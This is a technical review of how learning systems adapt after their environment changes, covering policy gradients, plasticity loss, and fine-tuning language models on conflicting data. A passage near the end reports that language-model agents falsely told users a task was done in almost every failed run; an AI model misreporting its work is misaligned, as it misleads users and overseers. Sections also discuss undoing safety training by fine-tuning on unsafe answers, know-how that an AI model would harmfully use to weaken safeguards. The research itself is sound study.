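At the end of a stable period of length t₀, the left side equals Δt₀. If the gap then reverses to size Δ′, the left side falls at the constant rate Δ′. The policy retraces its path and is indifferent again after

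delay = t₀ × Δ/Δ′

If the main service succeeds 80% of the time and the backup 50%, the main service leads by 30 percentage points. If the main service then drops to 20%, the backup leads by the same 30 points, so the delay equals the stable period. If it drops to 40% instead, the backup leads by only 10 points, so the delay is three times the stable period.

| Updates before the drop to 20% (learning rate 0.4) | Log-odds of calling the main service | Probability of calling the backup | Updates until indifference |
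|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.2% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 0.43% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 0.042% | 10,000 |

The fixed-world learner's delay is also proportional to the stable period, but that is because it builds up a large lead. The policy's log-odds grow only with the logarithm of the stable period, but the factor p(1 − p) makes a confident policy change very slowly. After 900 of the 1,000 updates it needs, the policy still calls the broken service 95% of the time, so its actions show little sign of adaptation until shortly before the switch.

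The quantity z + sinh z also equals the sum of all the reward gaps so far, so gradient training has in effect stored a full-history average in two logits. The policy chooses the two services with equal probability exactly when the average gap over its whole history is zero, which is also when a program that averages all its calls would rate the services equally.

### What sampling adds

A real agent doesn't know the expected reward of each action and has to estimate the gradient from the actions it tries. In the simplest version, each successful call raises the logit of the service the program called and lowers the other service's logit, while a failed call leaves both unchanged.

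After 1,000 healthy updates, this program calls the backup about once in 230 calls, so a successful backup call comes about once in 460. That success moves the log-odds 0.8 toward the backup. The broken main service still succeeds about 92 times over the same 460 calls, which moves the log-odds back by 0.3 in total. The average step is the same as before, but progress now depends on a few rare calls, so the delay can vary widely between runs. Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that failures also produce updates, but this doesn't change the average step.

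This is the same problem of infrequent sampling that occurs in bandits, and collecting data differently can help. *Ray Interference* (2019) studies plateaus, long stretches in which training hardly improves the policy, in a small problem with two situations and two actions. The plateaus disappeared when a uniformly random policy collected the data.

With two actions, the exact gradient always moves the policy toward the better one, but with three it may first move the policy toward an action that isn't the best. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with a 94% chance of taking the worst action, 5% for the middle one and 1% for the best, much like an agent whose favorite action has just lost most of its value. It moves first toward the middle action because it tries that action more often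 than the best one. The middle action's logit keeps rising as long as the worst action holds the average reward below the middle action's reward. Even with exact gradients, the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to escape.

Mei and Osband's remedy gives more weight to actions that are both rare and better than average. For the limiting version, which ignores every action that does worse than average, they prove an upper bound on the escape time. The bound is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the wrong action's probability to the best action's. It is also inversely proportional to the probability of not taking the wrong action, so it is large when the policy is confident in that action. With only two actions, the limiting version multiplies the ordinary speed by the probability of the wrong action, so it is never faster. It removes the trap that a third action creates, but not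 the proportional delay.

### How an entropy bonus limits the delay

Nothing in the basic gradient stops the logits from growing. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that a softmax policy reaches the best deterministic policy only as its parameters go to infinity. Many agents therefore also earn a small bonus for keeping their policy random, equal to a constant τ times the policy's entropy. For two actions, the equation becomes

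dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)(Δ − τz)

The log-odds can now rise no higher than Δ/τ. With a gap of 0.3 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 3, and the preference reverses within about 68 updates of the drop to 20%, however long the service was healthy. The bonus has much the same effect as the hazard rate in the rule for an observer who expects change, since both limit confidence. But halving τ to 0.05 doubles the limit to 6 and lengthens the longest delay about fourteenfold, to about 960 updates, because a more confident policy changes more slowly.

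The drawback is that the policy never settles on the better action. With τ = 0.1, it still calls the backup 4.7% of the time while the main service is healthy. Mei and colleagues prove for the general case that training with the bonus converges quickly, but to a mixed policy of this kind.

### Learning too much from early data

Deep reinforcement-learning agents use neural networks to represent the policy, the expected future rewards or both. They often store past interactions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that this repeated training can leave an agent unable to use later data.

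A simulated four-legged robot was trained to run with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that normally makes one update per step. In one condition, the agent collected 100 data points and trained on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. It had still not recovered after almost a million new interactions.

This resulted from how heavily the network had trained on the agent's 100 observations, not from their number. A Bayesian would count each observation once, so a million new ones would easily outweigh those 100.

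A second experiment showed that the agent had collected good enough data but its network couldn't learn from it. SAC performed badly when it made nine updates per step instead of one. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized agent, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

Their remedy was to reinitialize some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and keep the buffer. This raised SAC's average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656 on a set of simulated control tasks. A similar agent that learned from images improved from 569 to 762. Resets helped more when agents made more updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. On some tasks, they made little difference.

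The tasks in these experiments never changed. The agent's data changed as its behavior did, but there was no change point from which to measure a delay. The results show that early training can stop a network from using later evidence, but not how the harm depends on n₀.

### Losing the ability to learn

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and did worse and worse after it.

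Although this result resembles slow adaptation to a new regime, a control experiment suggests another cause. With constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Slow adaptation can't explain that collapse because the environment never changed.

Tests with images support this reading. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. The experimenters reset the output layer at the start of every task, so the network didn't have to detect the change. Its accuracy fell because it had become worse at learning. This decline in the ability to learn is called plasticity loss, and it differs from forgetting, which is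 worse performance on old tasks.

One of their tests comes close to varying the stable period. They scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way after every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million images, and presented 48 million images in total. Accuracy fell from task to task at all three rates. But they measured average accuracy over each task, so the results don't show how recovery time after a change depends on the length of the task before it.

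Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss goes together with three changes inside the network, each of which could slow learning.

Some units stop responding during training. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, the unit is called dead. It doesn't affect the output and receives no gradient, so training can't revive it. In the test with scrambled digits, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks, and the share reached about 60% with the Adam optimizer.

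The connection weights also grow. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists several ways this might do harm. Large weights can make the loss more sensitive to parameter changes, which makes training unstable. They can also push units or softmax outputs to extreme values, where gradients almost vanish. This happens in a softmax policy with very large logits, so growing weights may partly reflect a strong learned preference.

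Finally, the units in a layer become less varied, which Dohare and colleagues measure with the effective rank. If a layer's activity has ten independent directions of equal strength, its effective rank is 10. If one direction accounts for 90% of the total strength and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective rank is about 1.7. Such a layer may work well for the current task but has few useful features for the next one.

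These changes don't fully explain the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse without clearly worsening any of the three measures. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) write in *AltNet* that the precise cause is still unknown, because for every proposed sign, researchers have found cases where its link to plasticity loss disappears or reverses.

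### Why training may not repair the damage

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient training can't lead a network out of some poor states. The simpler case is a dead unit, whose incoming weights have zero gradient as long as it stays dead.

In the other case, two units produce the same output and affect the rest of the network in the same way, so they receive the same error signal. Every update then changes them identically, so they remain duplicates, and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. This is true for any data, so a new task doesn't separate them.

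To test this, Joudaki and colleagues widened a trained network by copying its units. Under ordinary training, the larger network behaved just like the small one, even with the Adam optimizer. In simple networks, one step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating the copies. Vision transformers could also leave the state where the copies match after a small disturbance, but they stayed close to it.

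The copies were artificial, and the proof applies only to exact duplicates and permanently dead units. A real network may come close to such a state without being completely stuck. Joudaki and colleagues give a reason to expect networks to drift toward these states. Training on one task tends to compress a network's features into a few dimensions, which often helps the network handle new examples of the same task but leaves it with less variety for a different one. A longer stable period might therefore do more damage, although the researchers don't measure how recovery time depends on the period's length.

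### Gradual change does less harm

Most experiments on plasticity loss switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compared abrupt with gradual switches on image and text tasks (not in reinforcement learning). In one test, a network had to memorize random labels for handwritten digits, and each task assigned new labels. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks.

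In the gradual version, the old labels became steadily less certain until they carried no information, and then the new labels became steadily more certain. Splitting the transition into two steps helped somewhat. In the comparison of step sizes, accuracy stayed almost perfect with 50 steps. The same pattern appeared in a code-deciphering text task.

Liu and Mou argue that training settles the network into a valley of the loss function. A small change in the task moves the valley slightly, so a few updates bring the network back to the bottom, but a large change can leave it far from any good solution. Their proof assumes that each step deforms the loss function only slightly, which may not be true of real task changes.

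Gradual change has the opposite effect on a change detector. A slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden jump of the same final size because the early observations supply little evidence. If plasticity loss were merely a delay in detecting the new task, gradual change should make it worse. Liu and Mou's results are therefore further evidence that plasticity loss is something other than a detection delay.

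### Slower steps or a damaged network?

One consequence of growing weights does resemble accumulated evidence. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant then doesn't affect the network's output, but it does make each update count for less. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express this as

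effective learning rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

for plain gradient steps. If the weights double in size, the network learns a quarter as fast, although nobody has touched the learning rate.

Lyle and colleagues trained a network on random image labels and replaced the labels 500 times. As its weights grew, it did worse on later tasks. When they shrank the weights back to their original size after each task, the network performed as well as a freshly initialized one. Shrinking the weights didn't change the network's outputs, so it reversed the slowdown without erasing anything the network had learned.

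A full-history average slows down in a similar way. In both cases, a falling learning rate can be useful while the task stays the same. Lyle and colleagues found that some agents need this decline to learn parts of a single task, and that preventing it can reduce their performance.

Warm-starting, or training a network on a smaller dataset before the full one, can cause the same problem. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on 1,000 pictures before giving it 160 passes through the full set. It was less accurate than a classifier trained on the full set from the start, and the gap was generally larger when the first phase was longer.

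In this experiment, the learning rate fell by 3% with every pass, so after 140 passes through the small set it was 1.4% of its starting value. Resetting it when the full data arrived closed the gap. When the first phase used badly degraded pictures instead, the same reset removed most of the gap, so in that case the early training may also have left the network with features that were hard to replace.

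The softmax policy's growing logits are the closest match to accumulated evidence among the mechanisms in this section. They record how much better one action has been, and opposing rewards reverse them in a predictable time. A shrinking effective learning rate resembles the falling weight of each new observation in an average. Dead and duplicated units are damage that more evidence for the new regime doesn't necessarily repair, and they don't record anything about which regime is true.

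### Language models trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem and earns a reward for the correct ones. Before this stage, the model is pretrained to predict text. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether pretraining holds back the later learning. It uses "primacy bias" to mean reliance on features from pretraining, which is broader than Nikishin and colleagues' use of the term for overtraining on early data.

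They began with a small digit classifier whose pretraining data they could control. The more the pretraining data favored some digits over others, the longer the classifier later took to learn the rare digits from rewards.

For published language models, they found that a linear approximation around the weights from before reinforcement learning reproduced the trained models' predictions almost exactly, with KL divergences between 0.04 and 0.13. The divergences were 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on written examples instead of rewards. Reinforcement learning had therefore mostly changed how the models used their existing features.

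Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty for 512 steps. The table gives the share of test problems that it could solve at least once in 128 attempts:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
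| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems scored highest on all three tests, but it improved on the starting model by at most about one point, and each setting had a single run. With a second model, training on hard problems lowered the score on two of the three tests, though by less than training on all problems did.

When training on hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, the model solved a smaller share of problems overall because it forgot how to solve easy ones. But its success on problems that the starting model had never solved rose steadily. The model could still learn, which is evidence against severe plasticity loss.

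Much of the slow progress on hard problems may come from how rarely the model samples a correct answer. The model wrote 16 answers per problem, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of these groups contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing about the problem from them. Nguyen and colleagues measured difficulty by the model's own success rate, so hard problems are by definition the ones it rarely solves, which makes it hard to tell how much of the delay comes from unsuitable features and how much from a lack of correct answers to learn from.

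The study also has no regime change in the usual sense, because the move from pretraining to rewards changes the training method as well as the data. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the length of pretraining, so their results can't show whether a longer stable period would make a model slower to adapt.

### What a reset removes

Resets can help with several of these problems, but they don't all call for the same one.

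| What slows the agent | Can new rewards alone reverse it? | What resetting the whole network does |
|---|---|---|
| Large logits from a long stable period | Yes, but the time is proportional to the stable period unless something limits the logits | Erases the old preference and everything else the network has learned |
| Low effective learning rate | Only slowly | Restores the rate, but shrinking the weights also works and erases nothing |
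| Dead or duplicated units | Not in the exact cases that Joudaki and colleagues analyze | Replaces them with working units |
| Old interactions in the replay buffer | Only as new interactions outnumber them | Nothing |

Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, resets only the units that contribute least to the output. In one of their image tests, it replaced about one unit in the final layer every 200 updates. A new unit starts with no influence on the output, so the replacement hardly disturbs what the network has learned. With this method and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant kept most of its ability to adapt to new friction. But the method repairs damage to the network and doesn't target old preferences. If a policy strongly favored an action that no longer earned reward, the units behind that preference would probably be among the most active, so the method would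 not reset them.

A penalty on large weights helps with both problems because it keeps the network adaptable and limits how confident the policy can become. Used alone, however, it made the ant's weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to a good way of walking. A large entropy bonus has the same drawback.

A full reset erases old preferences too, but the agent then performs badly until it has relearned the task. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared buffer. At regular intervals they swap roles, and the network that was acting is reset. On four simulated control tasks, this raised average performance throughout training by about 12% over ordinary resets and by 38% over no resets.

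Those tasks didn't change, so everything in the buffer remained correct. If the rewards had changed, a reset network would relearn the old regime from the old data. If the buffer keeps a million interactions from before the change and the agent samples all its data equally, the new regime supplies half of the training data only after another million interactions. The delay would again be roughly proportional to the stable period, despite the reset. A buffer that keeps only the latest 100,000 interactions, like that of one of the agents Nikishin and colleagues tested, would contain no old data after 100,000 interactions under the new rewards.

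## Language models trained again on conflicting data

After pretraining on a huge amount of text, a language model is usually fine-tuned on far fewer examples of the behavior its developers want. A later round of training can contradict an earlier one, as when a model that refuses dangerous requests is trained on answers that grant them. The detection delay here is the amount of new training needed before the model's answers switch. In experiments, models often switch quickly, although traces of the earlier training remain. If a model weighted all its training data equally, fine-tuning could hardly change it.

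### Why examples work faster than rewards

A softmax policy that learns from rewards can take as long to reverse as the stable period lasted, because a confident policy changes very slowly. Fine-tuning usually shows the model the desired answer directly, so the delay is much shorter. The following derivation is again an illustration, not a finding about trained models.

Suppose a model can either refuse or comply, with one logit for each answer. Let p be its probability of refusing, z the log-odds of refusing, and t the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The standard training step raises the logit of the answer in the example in proportion to how improbable the model found it, and lowers the other logit equally:

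while the examples refuse: dz/dt = 2(1 − p)

while the examples comply: dz/dt = −2p

A confident model barely changes while the examples agree with it, but moves at nearly full speed once they contradict it. If it starts out indifferent and the first stage has length t₀, the log-odds reach about ln(2t₀), and

delay ≈ [ln(2t₀) + 1] / 2

| Updates before the reversal (learning rate 0.4) | Delay when learning from examples | Delay when learning from rewards |
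|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 updates | 100 updates |
| 1,000 | 10 updates | 1,000 updates |
| 10,000 | 12 updates | 10,000 updates |

The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length of the stable period. If the first stage is mixed, with refusals in 80% of the examples, the log-odds settle at ln 4 and the delay stops growing.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model nevertheless tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits. They then treat a model trained on several datasets as one compressor for all of them. The probability it gives an answer is the average of the answer's frequencies in the datasets, weighted by dataset size.

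Their theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

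An average weighted by dataset size is a full-history average, so taken literally it implies the proportional law. If 20% of a million relevant pretraining examples show a refusal of a dangerous request, and every fine-tuning example does, the model would need 600,000 fine-tuning examples to refuse half the time. It would need six million if pretraining had been ten times as long. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, however, a few thousand examples visibly changed models trained on trillions of tokens. The theorem also assumes that the third dataset is statistically unrelated to the other two, but the experiments use data that contradict the alignment data.

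The average also doesn't account for the order of the data, which matters in practice. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) examined models that had seen test questions during pretraining. Questions seen early in training inflated the scores least. In one test, continuing training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of the accuracy gained from seeing the questions.

The training algorithm partly explains this fading. AdamW, a common choice, uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this makes the weights behave like an exponential moving average of past updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, an update's direct contribution shrinks to about a third of its original size after 33,000 steps.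 Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more weight decay than usual performed better after fine-tuning, sometimes even when they had been worse at predicting ordinary text beforehand.

### Does more alignment slow its reversal?

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model resists moving away from pretraining. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. In one comparison, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202, but some gaps were tiny. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the earlier version's answers may have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss.

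A second test comes closer to measuring delay. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more data in the first stage scored higher initially, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. This is the opposite of what the proportional law predicts. Under that law, reversing the effect of ten times as many safe examples should take ten times as many unsafe ones.

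Ji and colleagues repeated this test with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Larger models and those with more pretraining lost the behavior from the first round faster initially and more slowly later. Further tests on film reviews showed the same trend between 0.1 and 1.0 trillion tokens, and a 72-billion-parameter model also reverted. They present these results as curves and do not fit a law for the delay.

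Later work has mostly built on this account. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends it to individual training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, retested the account and confirmed only part of it. Their models also returned quickly to their original behavior, but the length of the first round of training did not affect how quickly. This held both for safe models trained to be unsafe and for misaligned models trained on good advice.

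The two studies may disagree because they varied different things. Ji and colleagues changed the number of examples, while Huang, Chen and Dong changed the number of training steps on a sample of fixed size. Variety also matters, since models trained on a single refusal sentence lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals. A delay that grows logarithmically could also easily look constant in such a test. In the two-answer illustration, making the first round eight times as long adds fewer than three updates.

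### What remains after the behavior has switched

Huang, Chen and Dong also checked whether traces of the first round remained in models whose behavior had returned to the baseline. They measured how much more probable the first round's data were under these models than under the original model. The table shows averages over their three runs on safety data with a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Steps in the first round | Remaining gain in log-probability per token |
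|---|---|
| 128 | 0.23 |
| 256 | 0.27 |
| 512 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.34 |

The trace grew by a similar amount with each doubling. A longer first round didn't noticeably delay the switch to the new behavior, but it helped the models relearn the old behavior faster when the researchers trained them on the first round's data again.

Individual facts can leave similar traces. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on repeated statements later failed to answer questions about some of them. The forgotten statements kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained, and most wrong answers gave the newest fact. Looking only at the answers would therefore make the old evidence seem to be gone.

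### When more evidence does make change harder

Repetition can make a fact harder to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to stop giving the correct answers to questions about these people. In a model with 20 million parameters, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% at a similar pace for both groups. But when the model had to complete the biographies, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent ones.

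The pattern also appeared in models of up to 210 million parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter model with real facts whose frequencies differed at least a hundredfold. This is the clearest evidence that more exposure to earlier data makes a language model harder to change. However, the experiment measured what the models retained after a fixed amount of training, not how long they took to switch. It also tested removing an answer, which is a different task from learning a new one.

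More pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on one test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. In separate tests on much smaller models, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more harm after longer pretraining, whereas a full-history average becomes harder to disturb as data accumulates.

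| Study | Earlier evidence that varied | Effect of having more |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | Faster reversal |
| Ji and colleagues | Pretraining tokens | Faster reversal at first |
| Huang, Chen and Dong | Fine-tuning steps | Equally fast reversal, faster relearning |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Repetitions of a fact | Harder to remove |
| Springer and colleagues | Pretraining tokens | More damage from the same disturbance |

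Only the study of repeated facts points toward the proportional law, and even there tenfold repetition didn't clearly produce a tenfold delay.

### Does it matter which data come first?

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) varied the order of training data instead of the amount. They define primacy sensitivity as the gap in final performance on a target task between a model that started with other data and one that started with the target data. In principle, they measure this gap after unlimited further training, so a delay that eventually ends would count as zero.

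The first experiments used small image classifiers. Each network trained for 30,000 updates on either correct or random labels, then for 120,000 updates on mostly correct ones. Small networks that had started with random labels remained less accurate than those that had started with correct labels, but this gap almost disappeared in large networks.

By the end, networks of every size had largely forgotten the random labels, so the result was not simply due to small networks retaining them. Harwani and Zheng conclude that differences in plasticity don't explain the result either. They propose that large networks can learn the new task with different units, while small ones have to reuse units that the early data shaped. The overlap between the most active units on the two tasks generally fell as network size increased, as this explanation predicts.

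But a network that forgets old labels may still learn new ones poorly. Harwani and Zheng suggest that plasticity loss makes units harder to reuse. Their evidence is therefore stronger against the old behavior persisting than against plasticity loss.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, the models saw either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them saw three batches of English for every batch of the alternative. At every size, models that started with an alternative predicted English worse than models that started with English. The researchers gave larger models more data, so this experiment doesn't test whether size alone would remove the gap.

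The comparison also confounds the order of the languages with the amount of English. English made up 87.5% of all batches for models that started with English, but 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng considered each half of training long enough for the models to converge. However, the batch sizes imply that even the smallest model saw only about three bytes of text per parameter, far below the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. Some of the gap may therefore come from too little English rather than from the order.

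### Are larger models more adaptable or more resistant?

In two studies, larger models responded better to the most recent training. Larger networks recovered better from unhelpful early data in Harwani and Zheng's image tests, and larger models in Ji and colleagues' study lost their alignment faster when new data opposed it. Ji and colleagues cite their result as evidence that larger models resist alignment more, but it conflicts less with Harwani and Zheng's than that wording suggests.

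The tasks also differ. Safe and unsafe answers compete for the same output, whereas the image classifiers used separate output layers for random and correct labels. A pretrained model may already be able to produce unsafe answers or negative reviews, so a few examples can bring that behavior back, but the image classifiers had to learn the correct labels from scratch. Ji and colleagues measured the effect of at most 2,000 opposing examples, while Harwani and Zheng measured what remained after long training. A large model could change quickly at first and still be affected by its earlier training.

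### When an instruction contradicts training

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested whether a company using a model could override the model's existing judgments. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to allow or remove 500 health claims and 500 social media posts without giving any criteria. They then gave each model a more permissive or a stricter policy. An item counted as a conflict if the model had removed it before getting the permissive policy or allowed it before getting the stricter one.

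The override success rate is the share of conflicts in which the model changed its decision. The researchers tried an instruction alone and, separately, light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Override success rate | Llama, instruction | Llama, fine-tuned | Mistral, instruction | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims, permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% | 80.0% | 59.0% |
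| Health claims, stricter | 10.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% | 49.5% |
| Posts, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Posts, stricter | 48.0% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 11.6% |

Fine-tuning did worse than the instruction in six of the eight cases. Three of the four health cases had only 515 to 527 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. The definition of a conflict also distorts the results, because it includes items that the new policy would leave unchanged.

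For Llama under the stricter policy, the subgroup rates imply that 99 of the 127 "conflicts" were neither hateful nor offensive, and such posts were labeled as allowed in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model correctly allowed 94 of them, but the measure counts these as failures. Among the other 28 posts, fine-tuning changed 22 decisions and the instruction changed 24. The apparent drop from 48% to 21% therefore comes mostly from the fine-tuned model having learned to allow harmless posts.

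This doesn't explain all the resistance. When told to be stricter about health claims, Llama removed only 17% of the false claims it had previously allowed. It may have allowed some of the rest because of factual errors, since a model that mistakes a false claim for accepted medicine would allow it under either policy.

Barreto and colleagues warn that inertia depends on the intervention, so a low success rate shows that a behavior resists a particular method and policy, not that it can't be changed. They also compared two finished models without varying how much earlier training either had received, so their success rates can't show whether a longer stable period makes a model harder to override.

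## Language-model agents whose tools or rules change during use

A language model in use normally keeps the same weights from one request to the next, so it can learn about its current surroundings only from its prompt, which may include the conversation so far and notes from earlier sessions. The detection delay is then the number of observations or tasks after a change until the model's predictions or actions switch. On simple sequences this delay can be very short. Agents that use tools often fail to switch at all, but the main experiments on them measure the failure rate rather than the delay.

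### Coin flips in a prompt

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, 2025) showed small open models a record of coin flips and measured the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. In one experiment, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50.

Ordinary Bayesian updating gave old flips too much weight to match the models' predictions. A version that discounts old flips fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. After each flip, it multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a number γ, then adds 1 to the count for the latest result. It estimates the chance of heads as the count of heads divided by the total. A γ of 1 weights all flips equally, while a lower γ gives older flips less weight, much as an observer who assumes a hazard rate does.

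The fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. The table shows what some of them imply for this coin. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate while the coin's bias stays the same.

| Model | Fitted γ | Flips until the average estimate returns to 50% | Random variation in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history average, for comparison | 1 | 50 | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 8 | 9 points |
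| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 6 | 11 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 2 | 19 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1 | 26 points |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1 | 31 points |

At the lowest values of γ, a shift in the estimate hardly counts as detecting a change. At γ = 0.31, the latest flip has 69% of the weight, so the estimate swings back and forth even when nothing has changed. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered γ in two of the three model pairs that allow a comparison and raised it in the third.

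With a constant γ below 1, as with a constant learning rate, the delay soon stops growing as the stable period gets longer. This follows from the formula, but Gupta and colleagues tested only one stable period, so they did not observe it. A discount that weakens as the record grows might fit 100 flips equally well and still produce a delay that keeps growing with the stable period.

### A change that the reply doesn't reveal

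In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied changes that agents can easily miss because their tools seem to work as before. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar expects an event's participants in a field named "attendees", and the other expects them in "guests".

An agent first completed a task successfully and then received a similar one, either on the same version or on the other. For comparison, some agents received only the final task. The experiments covered six models and more than 12,000 runs.

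If an agent used the old field name after the change, the calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field, stored an event without participants and returned the same reply as for a correct call. Since acceptance was certain whether or not the format had changed, it provided ln 1 = 0 nats of evidence. An agent that relied on these replies would never detect the change, however little experience it had. It could, however, search the documentation or look up the stored event. In some conditions, the new field name also appeared in the tool definition, a description of the tool that the agent received with the request.

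| Success on the final task | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field or value appears only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New field or value appears in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| A number changes its meaning, and the documentation explains it | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| A number changes its meaning, and the documentation doesn't explain it | 63% | 100% | 23% |

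Experience was most valuable, while it remained correct, in the last row, where the documentation didn't explain what the number meant. Agents without experience had to guess the meaning, or try a value and check the result. After the change, experience made agents much less successful than beginners. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done.

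Xu and colleagues also varied the number of earlier tasks, which is close to varying the length of the stable period. Success after the change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. When the version stayed the same, success remained at 97% or higher.

More experience therefore made a failure to revise more likely. But each run contained only one task after the change, so the result doesn't show how many tasks an agent needs before it switches and doesn't test the proportional law. The delay after ten earlier tasks could be ten times as long as after one, or only slightly longer. The agent might also never switch, because each failed call looks to it like another success, which may reinforce the old habit.

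### Confidence or copying?

Ten successful calls may make an agent more confident in the old format, but they also give it ten examples to copy. An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that copying matters more. They replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. In one version, the task ended with a lookup confirming that the stored result was correct.

With this confirmation, success after the change rose from 46% to 88%, even though an agent that weighed evidence should have been slower to abandon the old format, because confirmation is stronger evidence for it than a bare acceptance. The agents had copied the check along with the call, and 84% looked up the result of their first attempt, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. When the written task left out the check, success was 58%.

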